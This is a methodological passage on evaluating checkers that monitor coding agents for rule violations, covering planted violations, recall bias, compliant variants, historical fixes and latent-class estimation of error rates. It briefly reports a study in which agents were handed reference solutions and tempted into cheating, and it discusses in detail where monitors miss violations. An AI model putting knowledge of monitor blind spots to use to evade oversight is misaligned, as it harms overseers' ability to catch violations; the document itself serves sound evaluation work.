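### Confirming that a plant is a real violation

Software can do most of this work. *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (Bonett, Kafle and colleagues, 2018) describes μSE, a system for testing analysers that look for leaks of private data in Android apps. A "security operator" specifies what to plant, such as code that reads the user's calendar and writes it to the device's log, and a "mutation scheme" specifies where. μSE then runs the altered app and discards every planted leak that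 does not execute.

Discarding planted leaks that don't execute can remove most of them. In *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020) planted 30,117 leaks in eight apps. All of them compiled, but only 4,385 (15%) executed. If the other 85% could never run, a perfect analyser would have scored 15% on the unfiltered set. The filter can also be too strict, because a leak that did not execute during testing might still execute for a real user. If leaks in rarely used code are also harder to analyse, removing them makes recall look too high.

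A planted violation doesn't always need to execute. For example, an import of `requests` inside a function that never runs still breaks a rule against importing `requests`. The written failure condition should determine whether the code must run to count as a violation, as it does for human labellers.

*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) describes Bug-Injector, a tool built to test analysers of C and C++ code. Before planting a bug, Bug-Injector runs the program's tests and records the values of variables at each statement. Each type of bug has a template with a condition. For example, one template inserts a command that copies data to a memory address, but only where the variable holding the address is empty at that point in the run (a null pointer).

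Bug-Injector searches the recording for places that meet the condition and picks some at random. It inserts the command there using the program's own variables, then reruns the test to confirm that the condition still holds. Each bug therefore comes with an input that triggers it. If Bug-Injector had chosen the places by static analysis, it might have avoided code that the analysers under test also handle badly, making their recall look too high.

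A requirement written in ordinary English has no such condition to test. For SpecGuardBench, a benchmark of 291 requirements from 13 Python projects, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, used two language models instead. The process had four steps:

- Claude Opus 5 split the description of a software feature into separate requirements. For each one, it wrote a version of the code that broke only that requirement, along with test inputs on which the broken and original versions behaved differently.
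- The researchers discarded any broken version that the project's existing tests caught, or that gave the same output as the original on the new inputs.
- GPT-5.6 Sol judged three times whether the difference was a real violation, and the majority decided.
- The researchers ran the test inputs written for overlapping requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether every other requirement still held.

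Two authors reviewed 50 of the 291 tasks, and their final judgement agreed with the models' on 49. With one error in 50, the true share of faulty tasks could still be as high as about 11%. The violations are also harder to detect than usual, because they were included only if the existing tests missed them. A checker's recall may therefore be lower on SpecGuardBench than on a mix that includes more obvious violations.

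### How invalid and duplicate plants distort recall

An invalid plant, one that does not break the constraint, usually makes recall look too low. Suppose 20 of 100 plants are invalid, and the checker correctly ignores them while catching 72 of the 80 real violations. Its recall is 90%, but counting all 100 plants gives 72%.

The bias reverses, and recall is overestimated, if the checker reacts to the look of the planted code. Suppose it catches only 48 of the 80 real violations but also flags 18 of the 20 harmless plants. Its apparent recall is 66%, although its true recall is 60%. Reviewing only the missed plants raises the apparent recall to 67%, because it removes two harmless plants from the misses but leaves 18 among the hits. This is a form of verification bias, so researchers should test the plants before they run the checker.

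A planted violation in an agent run can be invalid because the researchers gave the agent an opportunity to break a rule and it did not take it. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the reference solution to create examples for a scanner that looked for signs that an agent had access to the answer to its task. The agents often ignored the solution and worked on the task honestly, sometimes failing, so the transcripts rarely showed clear evidence of access. If the constraint had been "do not use the reference solution", many of these runs would have been compliant, and counting them as violations would have made the scanner's recall look too low. The scanner almost always flagged runs in which the agent was told to reveal its access, but Mohl and colleagues considered these runs much less realistic. When researchers tempt an agent to break a rule, people still have to label what it did.

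Duplicate plants are real violations that test the same weakness again. Suppose a study plants nine types of violation once each and a tenth, the alias, 41 times. If the checker misses every alias and catches everything else, its recall is 18% by plant (9 of 50) and 90% by type (9 of 10). Duplicates of an easy type would instead inflate recall by plant. Recall in actual use depends on how often agents break the rule in each way, so neither figure is necessarily right.

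Duplicates also make the estimate look more certain than it is, just as several runs of one task do. Copies that differ only in spacing or variable names are easy to remove. To account for the remaining duplicates, the cluster bootstrap can resample whole types of violation instead of whole tasks.

### How the choice of plants changes recall

A checker's overall recall on planted violations is an average of its recall on each type, weighted by how many violations of that type the researchers planted. Kashyap and colleagues' results show how much this weighting can matter. They took 16 bug templates from the documentation and tests of two free analysers, the Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, and planted each template up to 30 times in each of two programs, grep and nginx. This produced 591 altered programs, each with one planted bug. The table gives the share of bugs each analyser found. The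 figures for the subsets are calculated from the paper's separate results for the two programs.

| Planted bugs | Number | Clang (shallow setting) | Infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 591 | 72% | 46% |
| Null pointers | 158 | 85% | 17% |
| Buffer overruns (access beyond the end of a block of memory) | 433 | 66% | 57% |
| Based on Clang's examples | 373 | 89% | 47% |
| Based on Infer's examples | 218 | 42% | 44% |

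Infer's overall recall is 46% largely because nearly three quarters of the bugs were buffer overruns. With equal numbers of the two types, it would have been 37%. The source of the examples affects the comparison between tools even more. Clang leads Infer by 42 percentage points on bugs based on Clang's examples, but that lead disappears on bugs based on Infer's. A checker's author who also writes the planted violations is therefore likely to get a flattering result, even unintentionally.

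Kashyap and colleagues note that nobody knows how common each type of bug is in real programs. It is also unknown how often agents violate most constraints in each possible way, so recall for each type of violation is more useful than overall recall. Anyone who later learns those frequencies can use them to recalculate the overall recall as a weighted average. Even the recall for a single type may not carry over from planted violations to real ones.

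Recall also depends on which flags count as detections. Kashyap and colleagues gave credit if the analyser reported a suitable type of bug on one of the inserted lines. They interpreted "suitable" generously, so a memory leak report from Infer could count as detecting a buffer overrun. A strict rule can reject correct warnings that point to a nearby line, but a loose one can count coincidental warnings as detections. On grep, Clang's shallow setting raised about eight warnings per 1,000 lines. If these were spread evenly, one would fall on a four-line plant by chance about 3% of the time. Accepting warnings up to five lines away would raise this to about 11%. Discarding flags that also appear on the original program removes most of these coincidences.

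Planted violations can also help in choosing a checker's settings for a particular project. Clang's default "deep" setting analyses programs more thoroughly than the shallow setting, but it found 64% of the planted bugs, while the shallow setting found 72%. The difference came entirely from grep, and the two settings performed equally well on nginx.

### Finding out why a checker missed a plant

Researchers can examine each missed plant to find out why the checker missed it. Bonett and colleagues used μSE mainly for this purpose. They traced the leaks missed by FlowDroid, a widely used analyser, to 13 undocumented flaws. One was that FlowDroid did not support fragments, a kind of app component found in more than 90% of the most popular Android apps. The developers of at least 13 research tools had built on this version of FlowDroid without mentioning the gap. FlowDroid's developers accepted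 a fix, but a later version still missed leaks in fragments.

Ami and colleagues tested two more analysers, Argus and HornDroid, and found another 12 flaws. All 25 flaws were present in more than one of the seven analysers they examined. They also found that flaws could return in later versions after developers had fixed them, which is a good reason to keep the planted violations and run them again whenever a checker changes.

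A checker can miss a violation because the evidence doesn't show it or because the rule applied to that evidence is too weak. To separate these causes, Zhong and colleagues asked four coding agents to write checks and test inputs for each SpecGuardBench requirement. When a check missed the planted violation, they replaced the agent's inputs with ones known to expose it. This fixed about two thirds of the misses by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose checks were mostly adequate but had been run on inputs that didn't trigger the violation. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about three quarters of the misses remained because the checks themselves were too weak.

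The same method works for a monitoring checker that misses the request to `blocked.test`. Researchers can write the request directly into the log that the checker reads. If the checker now flags it, the monitor had failed to record it; otherwise, the fault is in the checker's rule.

### Why specificity needs compliant variants

A checker that flags every run will detect every planted violation, so compliant cases are also needed to measure specificity. The unaltered originals are a poor test on their own, especially if the checker's writer has seen them. It helps to add compliant variants, which are changed versions that still obey the constraint, such as a file in which `run_cmd` is the name of a harmless function. Any flag on such a variant is a false alarm.

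SpecGuardBench reuses its planted violations as compliant variants. A version that breaks one requirement still satisfies the others, so the researchers can use it as a compliant variant when they test the check for a neighbouring requirement. The same could work for constraints on agents, since a run with a planted dependency breaks the rule against new dependencies but complies with the rule that protects the deployment file.

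The table shows how the four agents' checks performed on all 291 tasks. "Both right" means the checks rejected the planted violation and accepted every compliant version.

| Agent that wrote the checks | Missed the violation | Rejected compliant code | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenCode) | 33% | 27% | 45% |
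| GLM-5.3 (OpenCode) | 26% | 15% | 63% |

On planted violations alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked well ahead of GLM-5.3. The two are about equal when compliant variants are included, because GPT-5.6 Sol's checks also rejected more compliant code.

Testing only the original code would have missed most of these false alarms. On a subset of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3's checks never rejected the original, but they rejected a compliant variant in 12 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected the original in 4 tasks, and the original or a variant in 21. The agents had seen the original while writing their checks, and Zhong and colleagues found that they tended to copy details from it that the requirement did not mention.

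To test this explanation, they showed the agents the broken version instead, without saying whether it met the requirement. Claude Opus 5's checks then caught 33% of the violations, down from 66%. Across the four agents, the checks rejected the correct original in 12–41% of tasks, up from 0–15%. People who write a constraint checker while looking at one example run could make the same mistake.

The 15% to 27% in the table are shares of tasks, so subtracting them from 100% does not give the specificity for a single piece of compliant code. A task counts as a false alarm if the checks reject any of its compliant versions. If each task had three compliant versions, and the checks had a 7% chance of rejecting each one independently, about 20% of tasks would count as false alarms. The figures are also lower bounds, since testing another compliant version might reveal a false alarm that the existing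 ones did not.

Compliant variants do not replace real compliant runs either, because variants designed to resemble violations will produce more false alarms than ordinary work, where such near misses may be uncommon. When violations are rare, real compliant runs are plentiful, and a labelled random sample of them gives a better estimate of specificity in use. Variants are most useful for finding the causes of false alarms and for testing situations a sample might miss.

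### Small test cases do not measure error rates

Programmers call small invented test cases, like those for SWE-CC's checkers, fixtures. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCodeBench*, give a thorough example. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents can meet the demands of particular kinds of simulated user, and one of its checkers enforces the format of the agent's final message. They ran this checker on 133 fixtures:

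- It accepted all 30 valid messages, including one of exactly 180 words, the maximum length.
- It rejected all 93 invalid ones, including messages of 181 words and messages with missing or misordered bullet points.
- It withheld a verdict in all 10 cases where the evidence was missing.

This is good evidence that the checker enforces the format rule, and Wang and colleagues claim no more than that. They point out that the fixtures are not independently sampled tasks and that a message in the right format can still be false. The rule of three assumes a random sample, so we can't apply it to the 93 invalid messages to conclude that the checker misses at most about 3% of violations. Someone chose these messages to cover the cases they had in mind, and an agent might break the format in a way that nobody thought to include.

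Wang and colleagues also re-ran the checker on 35 earlier agent runs and got the same verdicts as before. Any checker written as ordinary code should pass this test, even if its rule is wrong.

A fixture can also be too simple to reveal what a checker misses. The null-pointer template in Bug-Injector came from a short example in Clang's own tests, which Clang flags correctly. When Kashyap and colleagues planted the same bug in grep, Clang missed it. To be realistic, planted violations therefore need to go into code, diffs and logs as large and untidy as those the checker will process in use.

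### Keep tuning plants out of the score

Planted violations are useful during a checker's development because they reveal misses that its writer can fix. But once the writer has used them to tune the checker, they are no longer a fair test of it, and the same is true of labelled runs.

Mohl and colleagues planted violations only in the data they used to develop their scanners. They then froze the scanners and scored them on different tasks, using human labels and no planted violations. Sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93% across all four flaws and both models. The scanner for access to answers had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84% with GPT-5.4, and 42% and 95% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling, which may have made these figures too favourable. Even so, the scanners would have looked far better if the researchers had scored them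 on the runs in which agents openly revealed their access.

Researchers who want to score a checker on planted violations should set some aside before tuning begins. A random split puts violations of the same type in both halves, so if the checker's writer sees 20 aliases in one half and fixes the checker to catch them, it will also catch the 20 in the other half. Holding back entire types, and preferably entire projects, better tests whether the checker can catch violations its writer has not seen. It also helps to have someone other than the writer design the violations used for scoring.

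## Whether recall on planted violations predicts recall on real ones

A checker that catches 90% of planted violations will catch 90% of real ones if two conditions hold. Within each type of violation, planted examples must be as easy to detect as real ones, and the mix of types must match the mix agents produce. Researchers can correct for a wrong mix if they know how often agents commit each type. A difference in difficulty within a type is more troublesome because it can't be detected from the planted results alone.

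### Correcting the mix of types

Suppose researchers test a checker for the constraint "add no new dependency" on 100 planted violations of three types. They also label a random sample of runs to estimate what share of real violations belongs to each type.

| How the agent adds the library | Planted | Caught | Recall | Share of real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the manifest | 60 | 60 | 100% | 30% |
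| Runs an install command | 30 | 24 | 80% | 40% |
| Copies the library's source code into the project | 10 | 2 | 20% | 30% |
| **Total** | 100 | 86 | 86% | 100% |

The checker caught 86% of the plants, but most of them were of the easiest type. To reweight the result, the researchers multiply the recall for each type by that type's share of real violations and add the products:

recall on real violations = 0.30 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.68

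This estimate depends heavily on the ten copied libraries. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 10 is about 3% to 56%, and that uncertainty alone would put overall recall anywhere between 63% and 79%. Any further planted violations should therefore be copied libraries.

Each violation type's share has to come from a sample that includes unflagged runs. If the researchers counted types only among flagged violations, copied libraries would seem to make up 9% of real violations, because the checker misses most of them. Reweighting with those shares would give a recall of 84%, close to the original 86%.

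Reweighting cannot correct for differences between planted and real violations of the same type. The researchers may have planted copies of whole libraries under their usual names, while agents rename the folder and keep only the functions they need. If the checker catches 5% of the agents' copies, its overall recall is about 64%, but the table would be the same.

It also cannot account for a type of violation that nobody planted. Suppose a fifth of real violations come from build scripts that download a library while the program runs, and the checker's recall on the rest is 68%. Its overall recall is then 54% (0.8 × 68%) if it misses all the build-script violations, and 74% if it catches them all. Researchers who find violations in the gold set that fit none of their planted types can report a range like this until they have planted some of the missing type.

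### Real and planted bugs in the same designs

The best way to test whether real and planted violations differ in difficulty is to put one of each in separate versions of the same code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did this for bugs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The checkers were twelve language models, each of which judged whether a short module matched its specification. They saw one module at a time and could not run it.

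The real bugs in this comparison were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Coder models made when writing circuits from specifications. The planted bugs were single changes to a correct module, such as replacing one operator with another or reversing a comparison. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the buggy version failed. For 42 designs, he had both a real bug and a planted bug to compare with the same correct module.

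| Reviewers | Real bugs missed | Planted bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21%) | 4 of 42 (10%) |
| The other eleven | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |

The reviewers missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones. Their recall was 94.4% on real bugs and 98.2% on planted ones, a modest gap because most of these models catch nearly everything. The gap was larger for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, whose recall was 79% on real bugs and 90% on planted ones. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no real ones.

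False alarms hardly changed. The reviewers rejected the correct modules 22% of the time in one set of runs and 21% in the other. Since the modules were the same in both, the difference probably reflects ordinary variation in the models' answers.

A different mix of planted bugs would not have closed the gap. Mahmud reports misses for six kinds of change, across all 50 designs with a planted bug. Reviewers missed the hardest kind, which swapped the two possible results of a conditional expression, 5.0% of the time (6 of 120). No mix of the six kinds can exceed that rate, while the miss rate for real bugs was 5.6%. The difference could be due to chance, since the two figures are close and the 5.0% is uncertain. But matching the real rate would have required planting almost only the hardest kind.

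Mahmud suggests that a planted bug is easier to notice because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a language model's own bug sits in code written to look right. This may not apply to ordinary constraint checkers, since how plausible the code looks does not affect a program that searches a syntax tree. Such programs fail on constructs their writers did not expect, and real violations may well contain more of these constructs than planted ones do.

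The 504 verdicts are also weaker evidence than they appear because they cover only 42 designs, each judged by twelve reviewers. Llama's nine misses must have fallen on nine different designs, but the other nineteen could have come from as few as three. If verdicts on the same design had a similarity *r* of 0.3, the 504 would carry about as much information as 117 independent verdicts. The gap would then be about as convincing as 7 misses against 2, which could easily occur by chance. Mahmud's significance test (*p* < 0.001) treats the verdicts as independent. After correction for multiple tests, no single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets. Resampling whole designs would give a fairer interval, and anyone can do this with the responses, all of which Mahmud has published.

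A reviewer can also reject a buggy module for the wrong reason. Across the benchmark's full set of 114 pairs, the reviewers rejected 1,309 of 1,368 buggy modules, a recall of 96%. Two language models then judged the reviewers' explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had labelled false. About 94% of the rejections identified the real defect, so recall falls to about 90% if only those rejections count. Mahmud did not check the explanations for the planted bugs in this way, so it is unclear whether the stricter count would widen or narrow the gap in recall between planted and real bugs.

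### Wrong labels on real bugs

A comparison like this needs correct labels for the real bugs, and six of the 120 pairs in Mahmud's first version were mislabeled. In those six, the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one. Three had failed their tests because of an explicit delay in the code, and three because of how the simulator handled the first moment of a run. Mahmud found the errors after running the reviewers, when he looked more closely at modules that had failed by a small margin or contained code known to confuse simulators.

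Reviewers who accepted those six modules were right, but the benchmark counted each acceptance as a miss. The six pairs made up 5% of the set and produced 59 of its 118 apparent misses. Removing them lowered the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

The modules with explicit delays had also created a false pattern. Ten of the 120 real bugs came from a fine-tuned version of the code generator, and most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of these. Three of the ten were modules with explicit delays. Once Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the remaining seven.

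Errors of this kind make real violations look harder to detect than planted ones. Researchers usually confirm a planted violation by comparing it with the original, but they may label a real one because a single test failed. They should reread the real violations that the checker missed before concluding that planted ones are too easy.

### Evidence from analysers and software tests

In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) claim that static analysers tend to be good at finding injected vulnerabilities but not real ones. They cite a 2023 report by Delaitre and colleagues on the sixth Static Analysis Tool Exposition, one of a series of exercises in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared analysers, but they give no figures for the difference. The claim also helps justify their benchmark, which labels most findings of the analyser Semgrep as false alarms without anyone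 reading them, on the ground that analysers find few real vulnerabilities.

Software-testing researchers have asked a similar question about test suites, and some of their results support using planted faults. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that tests detected automatically generated mutants about as easily as real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Planting can therefore make recall look too low as well as too high, particularly if the people who design the violations try to make them subtle.

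*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and not merely because they ran more of the code. But *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only a weak correlation among test suites of the same size, although the suites that caught the most mutants did detect more real faults.

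A correlation between recall on planted and real violations is enough to choose the better of two checkers, but not to estimate their recall on real violations. Suppose one checker catches 95% of planted violations and 70% of real ones, and another catches 80% and 50%. Recall on planted violations ranks them correctly but overstates both checkers' recall on real ones. Correcting a published violation rate from the first checker requires the 70% figure.

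### From fixtures to agents' code

Small invented test cases are even further from real violations. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested whether a short list of rules in the prompt made language models write safer code for tasks such as refunds and login checks. Nine checkers searched the code for bugs such as storing money as floating-point numbers. To test the checkers, Dhuri wrote one bad program and one good one for each of the 50 tasks. On every task, the checkers assigned to it flagged the bad program, and all nine passed the good one.

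The checkers then raised 171 flags on 500 programs by five language models. Dhuri reviewed a random sample of 18 flags and judged all of them correct. This suggests high precision, although up to about 15% of the flags could have been wrong. He did not measure recall, and he had designed the checkers to miss doubtful cases rather than raise false alarms.

His later experiment with rules files used eight classes of checker from this study's dataset, and all 31 flags were false alarms. The checkers' code may have changed between the studies, but a large part of the contrast may come from the prevalence of the bugs. The first study used tasks chosen to provoke them, and half the prompts gave no warning about them. If agents in the later study rarely or never made such mistakes, precision would have fallen sharply even with the same specificity.

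The earlier sample also contained little evidence about the two checkers that produced all 31 false alarms in the later study. Its 18 flags included three from the checker for exact comparisons of money and none from the checker for unsafe database queries. Dhuri had also extended both checkers during development because each had missed a bug. Extending a checker to catch more bugs can make it flag more harmless code, which might explain some of the false alarms, although the longer programs in the later study could also have been responsible.

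Real output can also be broken in ways that no fixture covers. Dhuri discovered after publishing the data that 16 of the 500 programs had been cut off partway through. The checkers that needed a syntax tree could not parse these files and returned no findings, so the study treated them as clean. The 50 pairs of fixtures could not have revealed this problem because they were all complete. Fourteen of the 16 programs belonged to the group that had received the rules, which made the rules look slightly more effective, but the results held when he left out the affected tasks.

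### Using historical violations and their fixes

Researchers can take real violations from a project's history instead of inventing them. The version before a fix contains the violation, and the version after it should comply. A working checker should flag the first version and pass the second.

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 297 published security vulnerabilities in 167 open-source repositories to test whether coding agents can write static-analysis checkers. Each of its 300 tasks gives the agent a fix and the code from before and after it. The benchmark then rebuilds the agent's checker and runs it on both versions. For C and C++ projects, a warning must disappear from a function that the fix changed.

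Telling the two versions apart was much easier than writing a good checker. Across 21 combinations of model and agent program, the checkers distinguished the versions in 74% of attempts, but only 32% of attempts passed every test. Some of the others failed because the agent ran out of time or worked poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode gives a clearer comparison. Its checkers distinguished the versions 91% of the time, and 49% were acceptable when He and colleagues ignored how the agent had worked. The rest mostly failed requirements that the two versions alone cannot test, such as raising few false alarms elsewhere in the project and detecting the cause of the bug instead of a detail of one fix.

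Historical violations are not a random sample of real violations, because someone had to notice and fix each one. This favours violations that are easy to see or that caused trouble. *CheckerBench* narrows the selection further. The fix must reveal a property that static analysis could check, and the code must build both before and after the fix. A person also guided an agent through up to three attempts at each task, and He and colleagues dropped the task if none succeeded, which removes the violations hardest to write a checker for. They also required a successful attempt to take at least 40 steps, which removes some of the easiest. More than a third of the remaining tasks (107) come from the Linux kernel. An existing checker's recall on the remaining vulnerabilities could therefore be higher or lower than its recall on all of them.

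Feiglin and Dar point out that a fix may be incomplete or introduce a new bug, in which case the fixed version is wrongly labelled compliant. Recently fixed code also differs from most compliant code, so a checker's false alarms on it may not resemble those it raises elsewhere.

A fix also shows only one way to comply. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for training coding agents, gives an example from markdownify, a program that converts web pages to plain text. An attacker could crash it with a heading tag such as `<h9999999>`, because it tried to print that many `#` characters. The developers' fix treated any level above six as level six, and their test required that behaviour. Four agents instead treated such tags as ordinary text, which is equally safe. All four failed the developers' test but passed one that checked only the size of the output.

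For constraints on coding agents, code review could supply similar pairs. If a reviewer rejects a change because it adds a library and the author then removes the library, the rejected version contains a violation and the accepted one does not. The pairs would leave out violations that reviewers missed, which may be the same ones that checkers miss. People may also break rules in different ways than agents do.

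A few real violations, preferably from a random sample of agent runs, are still useful for checking the planted ones. If a checker caught 90% of planted violations and real ones were equally easy to catch, it would catch five or fewer out of ten real ones only about once in 600 samples. Such a result would be good evidence that the planted violations were too easy or of the wrong types. Ten cases are too few to detect a small difference, however, because a checker with a true recall of 80% would still catch at least nine of them 38% of the time.

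## Estimating error rates from several imperfect checkers without labels

Gold sets and planted violations require knowing the true status of each run. A latent-class model instead treats that status as unobserved and estimates it, along with each checker's error rates, from how often the checkers' verdicts agree.

Suppose checker A flags 22% of runs and checker B flags 24%. If their verdicts were independent, both would flag the same run about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.24). If both flag the same run 15% of the time instead, some runs must have a property that sets off both checkers. The model assumes that this property is a real violation. Under that assumption, strong agreement beyond chance suggests that both checkers are accurate, and weak agreement suggests that at least one is poor.

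### The probability of each verdict pattern

In a hypothetical example, three checkers test the constraint "add no new dependency". A compares the manifests before and after the run, B looks for imports of libraries that the project did not use before, and C searches the command log for package installs. All three check the same 1,000 runs. The true prevalence of violations is 20%, which is high for this constraint but keeps the numbers readable. The checkers' sensitivities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and their specificities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90.

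The simplest latent-class model assumes conditional independence: among runs with the same true status, a flag from one checker does not change the chance of a flag from another. This often fails in practice. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, write that clinicians' tests rarely, if ever, satisfy it. When it holds, the probabilities within each true status simply multiply. The probability that A and B flag a run and C does not is

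P(110) = *p* × *Se*A × *Se*B × (1 − *Se*C) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*A) × (1 − *Sp*B) × *Sp*C

= 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0468

or 46.8 runs in 1,000. For any other pattern, each checker contributes *Se* and 1 − *Sp* if it flagged the run, or 1 − *Se* and *Sp* if it did not. The full table of expected counts is:

| Pattern (A, B, C) | Runs | Real violations | Compliant | Probability of a violation |
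|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 101.2 | 100.8 | 0.4 | 99.6% |
| 110 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 3.6 | 92.3% |
| 101 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 43.2 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 25.0% |
| 011 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 59.6% |
| 010 | 73.2 | 4.8 | 68.4 | 6.6% |
| 001 | 71.2 | 2.8 | 68.4 | 3.9% |
| 000 | 616.8 | 1.2 | 615.6 | 0.2% |

Researchers without labels see only the "Runs" column. The model has to recover the rest.

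The last column is the posterior probability, the chance that a run with a given pattern is a real violation. For a run that only A flagged, it is 10.8 / 43.2, or 25%. A majority vote would mark all of these runs as compliant. It would also mark every run flagged by only B and C as a violation, although two in five of those runs are compliant. The model estimates how much more weight A's verdict should get than C's.

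### Counting the unknowns

A model can have a unique solution only if the data supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With three checkers there are eight patterns, but their counts must add up to the number of runs, so seven are free. The unknowns are the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities, also seven. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the general count:

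| Checkers | Unknowns | Free pattern frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three checkers are therefore the minimum for a single set of runs. With exactly three, there are only as many independent counts as model parameters, so the model can match the observed counts perfectly and still be wrong. With a fourth checker, there are six more independent counts than parameters, enough to test how well the model fits.

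Having enough numbers in the table does not guarantee a solution. A checker that flags compliant runs at the same rate as violations adds patterns to the table but no information about the true status, so adding it to two good checkers does not help estimate the error rates.

### Working back from the counts

With three checkers, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. It uses Youden's index, *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is the rate at which a checker flags real violations minus the rate at which it flags compliant runs. A useful checker has a *J* above zero. In the example, *J* is 0.85 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.60 for C, though the researchers do not know these values yet.

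They begin with the excess agreement of each pair, which is the share of runs that both checkers flag minus the share expected by chance. A flags 22% of runs, B 24%, and both flag 14.8%, so their excess agreement is 0.148 − 0.22 × 0.24 = 0.0952. The other pairs give 0.0816 for A and C, and 0.0672 for B and C. Under conditional independence,

excess agreement of A and B = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J*A × *J*B

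and likewise for the other pairs. Dividing the figure for A and B by the figure for B and C leaves *J*A / *J*C = 1.42. The researchers now know that A separates violations from compliant runs 1.42 times as well as C does, but not how well either does in absolute terms.

The runs that all three checkers flagged supply the missing number. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the checkers' flag rates, and P(AB) the share of runs that A and B both flag, whatever C does. Then

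*t* = P(111) − *a* × P(BC) − *b* × P(AC) − *c* × P(AB) + 2*abc* = 0.0343

*t*² / (product of the three excess agreements) = (1 − 2*p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 2.25

The second equation gives *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16, so *p* is either 0.2 or 0.8. Taking 0.2 for now,

*J*A = √(0.0952 × 0.0816 / (0.0672 × 0.16)) = 0.85

*Se*A = *a* + (1 − *p*) × *J*A = 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.90

*Sp*A = 1 − *a* + *p* × *J*A = 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.95

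These are the values that produced the table. The same steps recover the rates for B and C.

### The mirror solution

The other root, 0.8, corresponds to the same solution with the names of the two classes swapped. Each sensitivity becomes one minus the old specificity, and each specificity becomes one minus the old sensitivity. Under this solution, 80% of runs are violations, A has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.10, and the other checkers are similarly bad. Both solutions give the same expected counts, so no amount of data from these checkers can distinguish them.

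Researchers choose between them by adding outside information, usually that a particular checker is better than chance (*J* > 0). Requiring both of its error rates to be below one half would be too strict. The 2025 paper *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* fits a latent-class model to repeated verdicts from one language model on whether an answer matches a reference. The smallest model tested wrongly accepted 79% of bad answers, but it was still slightly better than chance because it accepted about 88% of good ones.

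For a panel of language-model judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This works if most of the panel is reliable. For constraint checkers, it is safer to read a handful of runs that every checker flagged and see whether they broke the rule.

### Expectation-maximisation

Counts from a real sample differ from the expected counts, so the hand calculation can produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%. It also becomes unwieldy with more checkers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method that most later work uses. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each run's status from the checkers' error rates and estimating the error rates from the runs' statuses.

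The method needs a starting guess, which a majority vote can provide. In the example, at least two checkers flagged 195.6 of the 1,000 runs, so the initial prevalence is 0.196. Checker A flagged 176.8 of those runs, so its initial sensitivity is 0.904. It also flagged 43.2 of the other 804.4, so its initial specificity is 0.946.

The expectation step uses these rates to calculate a probability of violation for each pattern. For the runs that only A flagged:

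violation: 0.196 × 0.904 × 0.147 × 0.239 = 0.0062

compliant: 0.804 × 0.054 × 0.909 × 0.911 = 0.0358

probability of a violation = 0.0062 / (0.0062 + 0.0358) = 15%

The majority vote counted all 43.2 of these runs as compliant. The algorithm now counts 6.4 of them as violations and 36.8 as compliant, and it splits the runs in the other seven patterns the same way.

The maximisation step recalculates the rates from the fractional counts. Violations now total 194.1 across all patterns, and A flagged 174.4 of them, so its sensitivity becomes 0.898.

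| | Prevalence | *Se*A | *Se*B | *Se*C | *Sp*A | *Sp*B | *Sp*C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.196 | 0.904 | 0.853 | 0.761 | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
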